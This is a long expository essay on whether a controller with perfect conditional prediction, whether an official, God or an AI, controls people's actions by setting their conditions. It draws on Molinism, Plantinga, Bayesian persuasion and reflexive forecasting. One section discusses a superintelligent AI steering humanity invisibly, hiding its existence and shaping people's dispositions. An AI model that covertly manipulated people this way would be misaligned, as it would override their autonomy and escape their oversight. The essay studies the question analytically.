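# Whether perfect prediction makes setting conditions the same as choosing actions

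## What the argument claims and what it assumes

A person or institution can influence what people do without giving them orders, by arranging the options, prices, rules and information they face. Theologians, economists and writers on artificial intelligence have all asked how far this influence could go if whoever arranged these conditions could also predict every response. One answer is that, with perfect prediction, setting the conditions in which people act would be the same as choosing their actions.

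Suppose a town official wants a commuter, Anna, to cycle to work. The official can't force her to cycle and never asks her to, but does set the bridge toll and decide where cycle lanes go. The official also knows for certain that Anna would drive if there were no toll, take the bus if there were a five-dollar toll, and cycle if there were both the toll and a cycle lane. The official introduces the toll and builds the lane, and Anna cycles to work for reasons of her own, which she could explain.

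### The argument in steps

The *controller* is whoever sets the conditions, here an official but elsewhere a god, a government, an experimenter or an AI. *Conditions* are everything the controller fixes before the person acts. f(c) = a means that under condition c the person does a. f is the person's *response function*, and Anna's has three entries. *Exact prediction* means knowing f without error for every available condition. The *reachable set* contains every outcome that at least one available condition would produce. Anna's contains driving, taking the bus and cycling. It does not contain working from home, because she might do that only under a condition the official cannot set. When the controller deals with a whole population, a stands for everything that everyone does.

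*Direct control* means fixing the action itself, whatever the person would have chosen. *Indirect control* means fixing only the conditions and letting the person act. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, illustrates a similar contrast with two ways of making a car turn right. A driver turns the wheel, while a passenger asks the chauffeur to turn it. People also control their own moods indirectly, by putting on jazz or going for a run. The passenger's order is itself a condition, since the chauffeur hears it and then decides whether to comply. Commanding people and arranging their surroundings are therefore both indirect control, because both leave the person to act.

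With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The controller knows the response function: for every available condition c, it knows what f(c) is.
2. The controller can set any condition.
3. So the controller can select any outcome, by finding a condition that leads to it and setting that condition.
4. So indirect control equals direct control, and whoever controls the conditions of people's activity controls the activity.

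The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina used this idea to reconcile divine providence with human freedom. Rubio writes in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument* that a God who knew what free agents would do in various circumstances could arrange the circumstances in which they would do as God wills. Molina called such knowledge "middle knowledge". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* gives its general form as "if person P were in situation S, P would freely perform action A", which can be written f(c) = a.

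The numbered steps assume that the response function exists, so that each condition produces a single definite response. If Anna would sometimes cycle and sometimes take the bus under exactly the same conditions, the official could know only the odds. The steps also assume that f stays the same while the controller uses it. Anna might drive out of spite if she learned that the lane was there to get her out of her car. Finally, moving from "any condition" to "any outcome" requires the further assumption that every outcome is reachable, because knowing f and being free to choose c lets the controller choose only from the reachable set. Even if the official can predict Anna's response to every available condition, there may be none that would keep her at home.

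In one respect, the argument assumes more knowledge than a controller would usually need. To get Anna to cycle, the official only has to know one condition under which she will cycle, and can be wrong about all the others. Knowing the whole function matters when a controller wants to be able to pick any reachable outcome, or to be sure it has found the best one.

### Knowing what will happen and knowing what would happen

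The argument assumes that the controller can make perfect conditional predictions, such as "Anna would cycle if there were a toll and a lane, and would drive if there were neither." Unconditional predictions, such as "Anna will cycle on Monday," would not be enough, even if they were all correct and covered every person and every day from now on.

In the philosophy of religion, the doctrine of simple foreknowledge holds that God knows everything that will happen but not what people would have done in circumstances that never arise. Hasker (2024) argues in *Et Tu, Zimmerman?* that such knowledge could not help God decide how to act. If God consults it, it already includes God's own future acts. Deciding on anything different would make infallible foreknowledge false, so it is "always already too late" to decide. If God deliberates without consulting it, God has only the past, the present and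 the probabilities to go on, which is exactly what a God without foreknowledge would have.

The philosophers David Hunt and Dean Zimmerman, who defend the usefulness of foreknowledge, reply that God could consult part of it. In Zimmerman's example, Adam and Eve face separate temptations at the same instant in distant parts of the Garden. God looks up how Adam responds and uses the answer to decide which fruit to offer Eve. This seems to work because Adam's response does not depend on which fruit God offers her. Zimmerman accepts the restriction that a decision cannot rest on a belief about a future event that depends on that decision.

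Hasker thinks the restriction rules out far more than it seems to. In May 1940 German troops encircled an Allied army at Dunkirk, and calm seas and fog then helped the army escape. Suppose God foresaw the encirclement and arranged the weather in response. The weather leading up to the evacuation would also have affected the troop movements, so the details of the encirclement would depend on the decision God based on foreseeing it. Hunt proposed a less intrusive miracle, in which God gives the German airmen food poisoning by spoiling a consignment of sausage. Hasker answers that even rotting sausage gives off gas and heat, and nothing guarantees that these won't affect the foreseen events. His last objection is that the future already contains God's acts whether or not God looks at them, so God has no open options.

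That last objection depends on an infallible knower and a settled future, so it has little force against a human or machine forecaster. The restriction on circular decisions still applies to them. An unconditional forecast is useful when the event does not depend on what the forecaster does next. For example, a farmer who hears that rain is coming can bring in the hay. But the official wants to know how Anna would respond to the official's own decision about the lane. The forecast that she will cycle on Monday already presupposes that decision, so it cannot help the official make it. The official can instead use the list of what she would do with and without the lane.

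In economics, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) attributes the same kind of knowledge to online platforms. It defines "behavioral predictive power" as the prediction of future behaviour "conditional on current inducements". The platform compels nobody. At each moment it offers a user one of several products at a price. It can tell which low-quality products will look good to this user for a while, and the user does not realise this. If the appearance wears off quickly, the platform's knowledge leaves users better off on average, because it also steers them towards good products. If the appearance lasts, users end up worse off while the platform's profits rise, and the harm grows with the number of products on offer. In the terms used here, a controller with more conditions to choose from can do more with what it knows. The result is a theorem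 about a simplified market, and the platform in it knows much less than a full response function, so steering by conditional prediction evidently does not require exact prediction.

### Equal results and equal authorship

"Indirect control equals direct control" can be a claim about equal results or about equal authorship. The first claim is that the controller could get any outcome by fixing people's conditions that it could get by fixing their actions. The second is that the outcome is the controller's doing in the same sense as if it had fixed the actions itself. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, agreeing that the official can get Anna to cycle as surely as by force but denying that the official made her cycle.

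Some definitions of control do not distinguish between setting conditions and choosing actions. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A delivery company controls its deliveries in this sense, even though its drivers do all the driving, because it sets routes and incentives that reliably get parcels to doors. The paper discusses the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who recommend shaping conditions instead of issuing commands and present this as an alternative to control. Chin and colleagues reply that the mechanisms are very close to what they call control. If control is only reliable achievement, then equal results mean equal control. This definition is sensible for discussing whether parcels arrive, but it does not answer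 the question about authorship because it leaves out how the result comes about.

Even the claim about results needs qualifying. Nyholm points out that control can be more or less robust, meaning that it holds across a wider or narrower range of circumstances. Direct control would put Anna on the bicycle whatever her tastes. The official's plan relies on her tastes, and if she hated cycling, the lane wouldn't get her to cycle. But an official who could predict exactly would know this beforehand and look for another condition, perhaps a subsidy for electric bicycles. As long as some available condition leads Anna to cycle, the official can get the same result as direct control.

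This readiness to switch conditions also makes authorship hard to judge. In the essay *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250 and leaves. On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money. On another, your effort made no difference to the outcome, because the AI would have given you the full million if it had foreseen you doing no work. Someone who holds the second view accepts that, odd as it looks, an AI that gave you $1,000,000 outright and let you earn the same $999,750 on top would have interfered less, because every dollar you earned would have added to the total.

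The debate about Molina contains a more formal argument for equal authorship. *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions* gives the key step. Suppose God makes a world actual partly because a certain person would do A in it. There is no possible world in which God decides on that ground and the person does not do A, so God's decision seems at least logically to determine the act. This step is sound, and it explains why an exact predictor can be certain of success. But the decision rests partly on a fact about the person. The official could count on the lane only because Anna is someone who would use it, whereas direct control would not depend on that fact. The numbered argument does not supply the further principle needed to get from "the decision guarantees the act" to "the act is the controller's and not the person's".

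The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that the difference in authorship should not trouble anyone. His novel *Walden Two* describes a community whose planners design the environment so that people behave well and like it. In a passage that *Behavior control and design* (2012) reproduces, Skinner says critics find only one thing wrong with this world: somebody "planned it that way". He suggests they would have praised the same society if they had found it in a remote corner of the world and believed it had evolved naturally. This is a fair description of the disagreement, because critics can accept every result Skinner describes and still object that someone planned it.

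### Why the question arises for superintelligent AI

Some people expect that a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would satisfy the premise about prediction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that such a system would understand human behaviour perfectly and know exactly what to say to make people do what it wants. This is a conjecture about future systems, and nobody has measured such an ability.

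Other writers have hoped that a superintelligence would keep to the background. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictures a beneficial one that sets up a world with better rules and then fades from view, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises a future imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark in which an almost all-knowing AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People in either world would hold jobs, raise children and campaign for things in an environment that the AI manages. If the argument is sound, an AI that could predict them exactly would choose all of this activity when it chose their environment, and perhaps could not avoid doing so.

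The AI might also influence people before they face any particular decision. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that people develop in a world that already contains AI, so the skills and habits they bring to a new system come partly from the previous one. Over a long enough period, a controller of this kind would shape the response function as well as choose the conditions that go into it.

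Whether a particular controller could get equal results depends on reach, on how people respond to steering, and on prediction and its cost. Authorship remains in dispute even for a controller that passes on all of those. The argument therefore has to survive these questions:

- Does some available condition lead to the outcome that the controller wants?
- Do people keep the same response function once someone is using it to steer them?
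- How accurately can anyone predict the choices of individual people, and how far can anyone shift them?
- How far ahead can anyone forecast a whole society before small initial errors swamp the forecast?
- What would exact prediction cost, and could a controller manage without it by correcting the conditions as results come in?
- When people do what the controller selected, whose choice is the result?
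- Can a controller that foresees the response to everything it might do still leave the choice to people?

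## Finding which outcomes can be reached by setting conditions

A controller with exact prediction knows the response function but cannot change it. Suppose Anna has a neighbour, Ben, who crosses the same bridge to work. The official can choose among three conditions and knows what both neighbours would do under each.

| Condition | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | Drives | Drives |
| Toll | Takes the bus | Takes the bus |
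| Toll and cycle lane | Cycles | Takes the bus |

Ben has the same three possible actions as Anna. Two of the conditions lead him to take the bus and none leads him to cycle, so his reachable set contains only driving and the bus. He owns a bicycle and nobody is stopping him from using it, but he wouldn't cycle under any condition that the official can set. Direct control could make him cycle, but better prediction couldn't, because the official already knows how he would respond to every condition. Choosing the condition by lottery wouldn't help either, since Ben would then drive on some days and take the bus on others.

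Step 3 of the argument therefore holds only for outcomes in the reachable set, and how much control this gives depends on the size of that set.

### A limit from counting

The official may be unable to bring about a joint outcome even when he or she could get each person to do their part separately. Anna and Ben have nine joint choices, and the official can bring about three: both drive, both take the bus, or Anna cycles while Ben takes the bus. The official can get Anna to drive or Ben to take the bus, but not both on the same day, because the toll that makes Ben stop driving also makes Anna stop.

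The share of joint choices a controller can reach falls quickly as the group grows. Each condition leads to one joint choice, so m conditions lead to at most m joint choices. If n people each choose between two options, there are 2^n joint choices. Twenty people have 1,048,576, so a controller with 1,000 conditions can reach less than 0.1 per cent of them. Adding ten more people multiplies the number of joint choices by 1,024 but leaves the number of conditions the same.

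Conditions often consist of separate yes-or-no settings, such as toll or no toll. With k settings, there are 2^k conditions, so a controller needs at least as many settings as there are people to reach every joint choice. A thousand conditions correspond to only about ten settings. Even twenty settings might not be enough for twenty people, because several conditions can lead to the same result, as two do for Ben.

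The limit matters less to a controller with coarse aims. If the official only wants less traffic, only the number of cyclists among the twenty people matters, and there are just 21 possible totals. A few dozen conditions might reach them all. A controller that wants one particular joint choice needs only one condition that leads to it, and may happen to have one. But the argument's conclusion is that the controller controls people's activity, which includes who does what, and a single shared environment gives only very coarse control over that.

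The counting limit lifts when the controller can set separate conditions for each person and the people's responses do not interact. Suppose the official can make private offers, and each of the twenty people has one offer that would lead to cycling and another that would lead to driving. Forty offers are then enough to produce any of the 1,048,576 joint choices, because the official can combine them freely. (Finding the right offers may be expensive, which is a separate matter.)

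Both requirements are needed. If Ben would take the bus only for the pleasure of Anna's company, no pair of private offers will get him to take the bus while she cycles. Separate conditions also can't fill gaps in one person's own reachable set. If no offer would get Ben to cycle, no outcome in which he cycles can be reached.

### Fixing what counts as a condition

The official could get Ben to travel by bicycle if any intervention counted as a condition. Guards could strap him to the back of a tandem, or a surgeon could alter his brain so that he loved cycling. The reachable set would then contain everything Ben could physically do, and the argument's conclusion would be true. But it would be trivially true, because direct control would be one of the conditions. The claim that indirect control equals direct control is only interesting if the two are defined differently.

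So we have to decide which conditions are permitted before asking which outcomes they can produce. We should exclude restraint because it produces the result regardless of the response function. The tandem moves off whether or not Ben would have chosen to ride it. We should exclude rewiring because it replaces the response function. The surgeon has produced someone who responds differently to the old conditions, rather than finding a condition under which Ben, as he is, would cycle.

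The boundary is not sharp. An official who removes Ben's options one at a time ends up restraining him, and years of schooling or advertising can change a person's tastes as thoroughly as surgery. Still, anyone judging a particular controller can list what it is allowed to do and then work out which outcomes it can reach by those means. The answer does not carry over to a longer list.

### How far information alone can move a judge

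*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a controller that can set only one kind of condition, the information another person receives. The controller cannot pay her or change what she gains from any action, and it cannot lie about the information or hide it once it exists. She is "Bayesian", meaning she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. These restrictions make it possible to calculate which outcomes the controller can reach.

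Their main example is a prosecutor who faces a judge. Both start out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. They assume she convicts at exactly 50 per cent, where she is indifferent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

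Among 100 such defendants, 30 would be guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge knows only that each defendant has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty, so she acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty.

The prosecutor can get more convictions by making the investigation a little less accurate. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) find the best policy by starting from the perfect investigation and adding errors. Suppose the test sorts defendants into two piles, "convict" and "acquit", and wrongly puts 10 innocent people in the "convict" pile. That pile now holds 30 guilty people and 10 innocent ones, so the judge thinks each is 75 per cent likely to be guilty and convicts all 40. The prosecutor can keep adding innocent people until the pile holds 30 of each. Each person is then exactly 50 per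 cent likely to be guilty, and the judge still convicts all 60. If he adds one more, the probability of guilt falls to 30 in 61, or about 49 per cent, and she acquits the whole pile.

The best investigation therefore always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7, or 30 of the 70 innocent defendants in every 100. The judge convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

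No investigation could do better, because the judge's average belief has to equal the belief she started with. The two piles contain 30 guilty people between them however the prosecutor sorts the defendants. If the judge judges each pile correctly, her beliefs, weighted by the size of the piles, must average 30 per cent. Here they do:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

If the judge could foresee that the evidence would make her more suspicious on average, she should already be more suspicious. This limits the share of defendants she can convict. Let q be that share. She believes each convicted defendant is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so they contribute at least 0.5q to her average belief in guilt. That average is 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. By the same reasoning, for any starting belief p below one half, q cannot exceed 2p.

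Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so some investigation will produce any set of beliefs that averages to the starting belief. They also show that the prosecutor would do no better under any other rules of communication, even if he already knew the truth and could say anything. The ceiling therefore comes from the judge, not from the prosecutor's ignorance of who is guilty or of how she will decide, since he knows exactly how she will respond to every possible belief. The investigation also leaves her no worse off. She would have been right about 70 defendants if she had acquitted everyone, and she is right about 70 now, 30 guilty and 40 innocent.

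The best policy depends on knowing her threshold precisely. If she required 51 per cent, the pile of 60 would yield no convictions. A prosecutor who wasn't quite sure of the threshold could put only 58 people in the pile, making guilt about 52 per cent likely, and lose only two convictions. Exact prediction therefore helps, but a small margin of safety provides most of the same benefit.

A different list of permitted conditions would change the ceiling. A prosecutor who could bribe the judge might get all 100 convictions. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) shows that selective disclosure can remove the ceiling even without bribes. In its example, the chance of guilt is one third, which makes the usual ceiling two thirds. If the prosecutor publishes only some of the statistics that describe how his investigation works, he can induce conviction with certainty,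 because the judge's beliefs then have to agree only with the published figures and the true average no longer limits them. The 60 per cent ceiling therefore depends on the judge understanding how the prosecutor produced the evidence.

The two must also start with the same estimate of guilt. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016) shows which beliefs a sender can induce when the sender and receiver start with different estimates, and that under certain conditions the sender can gain for almost any pair of starting estimates.

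The difference between shared and separate conditions matters again when there are several people to persuade. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends to information that everyone sees. It also extends to private messages if each person cares only about her own action and the sender's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each person's action. The method fails for private messages when people care about what the others do. For example, a bidder in an auction might hold the same belief about a painting's value in two cases but bid differently because in one she suspects that her rivals know more. Since her belief about the value no longer determines her bid, the sender has to work out how everyone would respond to everyone else.

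### Worlds that God could not bring about

Theologians studied the limits on which outcomes can be reached long before economists did. In Molina's scheme, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, God's knowledge has a logical order, not a temporal one. "Natural knowledge" covers what is necessary, such as arithmetic, and what is possible. Middle knowledge comes next, and God uses it to decide what to create. God has "free knowledge" of what actually happens only after that decision. The contents of middle knowledge could have been different, but God has no influence over them.

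Molina needed this last feature because he believed in what is now called libertarian freedom. On this view, nothing determines a free act in advance, and God cannot cause one. God therefore knows the response function but cannot control what it contains. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, compares the response facts to a hand of cards that nobody in particular dealt to God.

Modern followers of Molina, known as Molinists, claim that God has "full providential control" over free actions. Bergmann takes this to mean that God can bring about any free action that a creature would perform in some circumstances it could be in, and that no other free actions ever occur. God therefore has complete control within this reachable set, but Bergmann denies that God can bring about every possible free action.

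The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gave the best-known argument that some possibilities must lie outside the set. A "possible world" here is a complete way that things could have gone. God "strongly actualises" something by causing it, and "weakly actualises" it by causing something else in response to which it would happen. This distinction closely matches the one between direct and indirect control. In *Tooley and Evil*, Plantinga (1981) restates the argument using the example of Curley Smith, a mayor of Boston who has taken a bribe of $35,000, and asks what Curley would have done if the offer had been $20,000.

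1. There is a possible world, W, in which God causes Curley to receive the smaller offer, leaves him free, and he accepts. Call everything that God causes in this world T.
2. Because Curley is free, there is another possible world, W*, in which God causes exactly the same things, T, and Curley refuses.
3. Either Curley would accept if God caused T, or he would not.
4. If he would accept, God cannot bring about W*. If he would not, God cannot bring about W.

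There is therefore at least one possible world that God cannot bring about. In terms of the table, each row has only one entry, so the other possible entries are unavailable under that row's condition.

The philosopher Michael Tooley objected to the third step, arguing that perhaps neither statement about Curley is true. Plantinga replied that he found the step plausible and had also given a version of the argument without it. The argument does need libertarian freedom, because if an act could be free even though God caused it, God could have Curley accept in one world and refuse in the other.

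Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that God cannot get Curley to refuse a bribe under exactly T. God may still be able to get him to refuse by arranging for a smaller bribe, or for his mother to be in the room. To show that an outcome is entirely beyond indirect control, someone would have to show that it appears in no row of the table.

### Whether everyone could go wrong under every condition

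Plantinga proposed a possible case of this kind, which he called "transworld depravity", in reply to the argument that a good and all-powerful God would have created free people who always do right. There are possible worlds in which a certain person is free to do wrong but never does. The person suffers from transworld depravity if they would have done something wrong whichever of these worlds God tried to set up. If every possible person were like this, God could not create a world with moral good and no moral evil. Plantinga did not claim that people really are like this, only that they could have been, which is all his reply requires.

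Otte (2009), in *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds*, showed that not everyone could suffer from transworld depravity as Plantinga originally defined it. Imagine a world in which Adam makes a single free choice, whether to kill himself, and decides against it. God then announces that Adam has chosen well and makes him ruler of Eden. Under the original definition, whether Adam suffers from transworld depravity depends on what he would have done if God had caused everything that God causes in this world. That includes the announcement, which God can make only if Adam has chosen well. Adam could not have gone wrong under those conditions, so he does not suffer from transworld depravity.

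Including only the world's history up to the moment of choice does not fully repair the definition. God might foresee Adam's choice and tell the angels beforehand, and the announcement would again guarantee the act. Otte therefore counts only the part of that history that does not depend on how the choice turns out. Hanna (2022), in *Resurrecting the Logical Problem of Evil*, notes that Plantinga accepted this repair. The same precaution applies to any response function. A condition that includes a reaction to the act, or a correct forecast of it, already guarantees the act, so including it makes the controller look more powerful than it is.

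Another difficulty Otte noticed is that one person's response can determine whether a second person exists to respond. If Adam kills himself before having children, his son Abel never exists and so never has the chance to do wrong. Otte's final definition allows for this because it depends on what Abel would do if the history leading up to his choice had somehow come about.

In *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, Alexander Pruss argues that transworld depravity is impossible even after the repair. In his example, Eve must either eat an apple or dance a jig, and God can forbid one of the two. Eve has some wish to obey God and no wish to disobey for its own sake. If she would dance when God forbids the apple, she does no wrong. If she would eat the apple anyway, she would surely also eat it if God forbade the jig, since she would have one less reason not to. In that case God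 should forbid the jig. Either way, God can choose a prohibition that Eve would obey.

The argument rests on what Pruss calls a domination principle. Under this principle, someone who would choose an action under one condition would also choose it under another that strengthens the reasons for it or weakens the reasons against it. Molinists can reject the principle, but he thinks they would then probably have to say that free choices need not be explained by the chooser's reasons. The principle would help any controller, because people who respond to reasons in this regular way cannot have some of the response functions least favorable to the controller.

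Pruss extends the example to n people in distant parts of Eden. God speaks to each separately, and nobody's choice depends on anyone else's or on what God has said to the others. There are 2^n combinations of prohibitions, and God can pick the one under which everybody obeys. The counting limit stops applying in exactly these circumstances.

God gains obedience in this example, but not any particular action. If Eve would eat the apple no matter what, God can make eating it the right thing to do but cannot get her to dance. Similarly, an official could achieve perfect compliance with the traffic laws by forbidding only what nobody was going to do. Whether an outcome is reachable can therefore depend on how someone describes it.

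Cowan (2021), in *Let's Play GOLF!*, proposes a different way to get a world without wrongdoing, which is to allow God to set more kinds of conditions. God could "wire" people to understand evil but find it repugnant and never want to do it. They would still choose freely among good options, some better than others. Cowan calls this Good Oriented Libertarian Freedom. If God may do this, he can always create a world without moral evil, whatever the facts about how people like Curley would respond.

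Plantinga's reply to the problem of evil concerns people who are free to do wrong as well as right, so it excludes people who are not free to do wrong. Cowan answers that people could do moral good without that freedom, and that Plantinga has given no adequate reason to insist on it. They disagree about which worlds are worth having and what God may do to get them, and neither needs to dispute how much God knows.

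### When the response facts leave almost nothing to choose

Transworld depravity would put one valuable outcome out of reach. In *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, Rubio considers response facts that would put nearly everything out of reach. Molinists call a possible world "feasible" if the response facts leave it available. Rubio asks what would happen if very few worlds were feasible, or if the feasible worlds were all much alike. He calls this "providential collapse".

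In the most extreme form, the response facts alone imply what every actual person does, and God has no control over it. In a milder form, each possible person has one fixed career, which they will live out if God creates them. God can then choose only whom to create, and cannot always choose people independently. If Smith's career includes a conversation with Jones, Jones's must include one with Smith, so God has to create both or neither. Rubio also counts it as collapse if God can choose among infinitely many worlds but they differ only in something like the number of stars. He measures God's options by what share of all possible worlds they make up and by how much they vary.

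The basic argument for collapse needs two assumptions:

- **Plenitude.** For every person, every circumstance and every action the person could perform in it, God knows either that the person would freely perform the action or that the person would not.
- **A strong logic of "would" statements.** Rubio uses the system of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. It includes the rule that for any p and q, either q would be true if p were, or q would be false if p were.

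The circumstance could be something that is true whatever happens, such as 2 + 2 = 4. By the first assumption, God knows either that Eve would eat the apple in that circumstance or that she would not. If she would, then she will eat it in every world God could create that contains her, because the circumstance holds in all of them. God can prevent this only by not creating her. The same reasoning applies to everything else she could do, so she does the same things in every world that contains her. In the table, Eve's column has the same entry in every row.

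The obvious response is that "2 + 2 = 4" is not a circumstance in which anyone acts. Molinists can limit which circumstances count, an approach Rubio calls the way of constraint. The Molinist Thomas Flint requires a circumstance to be complete, meaning it includes everything that all agents have done up to the moment of action and are doing at that moment. A circumstance this detailed will not usually hold in every world, so the simple argument fails.

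Rubio thinks collapse remains possible even so. He takes the history of a world up to an act and subtracts the act, leaving a detailed circumstance. The subtraction can often be done in several ways, each giving a slightly different circumstance. He then relies on centering, the principle that if p and q are both true, then q would be true if p were. Centering guarantees that in the actual world each of these circumstances is matched with what the person did. Nothing guarantees this for any other world. So it seems possible to him that the only worlds with a complete set of matching facts are those in which everyone does what they actually do. If those were God's only options, God would have almost no control over what people did.

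He says he has no proof of this. His defence is that Molinists also rely on unproved possibilities, such as universal transworld depravity. That is a fair point against a Molinist who relies on one such possibility and dismisses the other, but it does not give anyone else much reason to expect a collapse.

Molinists could instead weaken the logic, which Rubio calls the way of restriction. Dropping Stalnaker's rule is not enough, because a similar argument works with centering. Some philosophers doubt centering for independent reasons. Bergmann points out that it turns any two unrelated truths into a true "would" statement. Marie Holmes won a lottery in 2015 and Hillary Clinton won the Iowa caucus in 2016, so centering implies that if Holmes won the lottery, Clinton would win the caucus. His version of Molinism holds that centering may be false, even in forms restricted to free choices. A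 Molinist who agrees need not accept the step from centering to collapse.

Rubio replies that giving up centering could leave too few response facts for God to use, and that the weaker logic still does not rule out collapse. For example, it might be false that Eve would eat the apple and also false that she would not. God would then have to create her without knowing what she would do. Rubio calls the version that Molinists need "Goldilocks Molinism", which has enough response facts to guide God but not so many that they settle everything.

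A last reply is that God has at least one real choice as long as creating nothing is an option. Rubio answers that this is a poor substitute for control over a world, and that it helps only if God existing alone would be a good enough alternative. Some theologians think it would be, because nothing God created could add to the value God already has. Others hold that God could have refrained from creating, but don't claim that the result would have been as good.

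The basic proof has little relevance to a human or machine controller, because its conditions are by definition things it can vary. Rubio's underlying complaint applies much more widely. Traditional theology holds that God depends on nothing else for anything important, yet on Molina's account the extent of God's control depends on response facts that God did not choose. The control of an official who knows everything about Ben also depends on response facts that the official did not choose. Ben's column could have contained cycling, but it doesn't. The facts could also have given the controller far more control. Dean Zimmerman describes a case in which God could get people to do anything at all, and the difficulty there is whether such people would be free.

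## Checking whether people respond differently once they are being steered

So far, Anna has responded only to the toll and the cycle lane, not to the fact that the official chose them to change how she travels. If she found out, she might drive out of spite, and the official's table would become wrong because the official had used it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The simplest case is a *reflexive prediction*, a forecast that changes what it predicts when someone announces it or acts on it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so there is no glut and the price may even rise. Forecasts about nature can fail in the same way. Zoologists once expected the snow leopard to die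 out soon, but governments and conservation groups acted on the warning and the population stabilised.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because the public reacts to them (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon, showed that this was too pessimistic, since a forecaster who knows how the public will react can allow for the reaction in advance.

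Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of commuters will drive over the bridge tomorrow, and people who expect heavy traffic stay away:

actual share = 0.7 − 0.4 × forecast share

If the station forecasts that 70 per cent of commuters will drive, only 42 per cent do, so the forecast is wrong. A correct forecast f must satisfy f = 0.7 − 0.4f, which gives f = 0.5. If the station announces that half of commuters will drive, half of them do.

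Some forecast of this kind always exists if the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the actual share cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. The two must therefore be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. The 1954 papers proved this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of many quantities at once.

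Finding the right forecast is harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how much people will believe the announcement, because the self-consistent forecast depends on how much they believe it. If half the commuters ignored the radio and behaved as if the roads would be empty, the reaction would be 0.7 − 0.2 × forecast, and the correct forecast would be about 58 per cent.

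People's reactions to a forecast can also change abruptly. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected that Simon's result fails for some ordinary elections. Suppose 55 of 100 voters support a candidate, but 10 of them will switch to her opponent if a forecast shows her winning. She gets 45 votes if the forecast is above 50 and 55 votes otherwise, so no forecast comes true. If only three voters would switch, a forecast of 52 would be correct. Harel adds that reactions to prices can be abrupt too, because many shoppers who would pay $39.99 refuse to pay $40. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

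A controller may not care whether its announcements are true. An announcement is one of the conditions it can set, and the radio station can get any share of drivers from 30 to 70 per cent by choosing what to announce. It would get the quietest bridge by forecasting that everyone will drive. But only the 50 per cent outcome follows from a true forecast, so a station that had to be accurate would have only that outcome in its reachable set. It could reach the others by lying, but only for as long as people believed it.

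Truthful announcements give more control when people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect from others, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If every depositor is a tracker and believes whatever the government says, the government can announce that the bank will survive or that it will fail, and be right either way. Before the announcement, it might have been unable to make a correct private forecast, because the depositors' expectations of each other were not yet settled.

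### A person who defies every prediction

Suppose Ben becomes a contrarian. He takes the bus if the official announces that he will drive, and drives if the official announces that he will take the bus, so no announced forecast can be correct. Harel models this as a two-stage game in which a forecaster names an action and the person then chooses one. The person always does better by choosing a different action from the one named. Grunberg and Modigliani had noticed this case but thought it had little practical importance. Harel is less sure, because wheat growers who want a higher controlled price might deliberately produce less than the ministry's economist predicted, accepting a one-season loss to discredit the economist. This would be hard to show, because the growers would hide it.

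However, Ben's response function is definite, so an official who wants him to take the bus can announce that Ben will drive. To escape this control, Ben would have to defy the official's private prediction as well as the public one.

Scriven argued that a person could defy a prediction without hearing it. Suppose Ben has all the information that the official has about him and has time to work out what it implies. Then he can derive the official's prediction and do something else. If the information implied that Ben would drive, he would take the bus, so the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. The official can't prevent this by keeping the prediction secret, or by gathering more information if Ben acquires it too. Scriven concluded that such a person is essentially unpredictable.

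The argument applies only to someone who cares enough about being unpredictable. In Scriven's definition, the value of surprising the predictor must exceed the difference between the person's best and worst options. Suppose proving the official wrong is worth $20 to Ben, and he prefers the bus to driving by $5. If the official predicts that he will take the bus, he will drive. But if the official pays him $30 to take the bus, he prefers it by $35, which is more than the $20 he would gain from defying the prediction. A controller who can offer enough can therefore sometimes make a person predictable.

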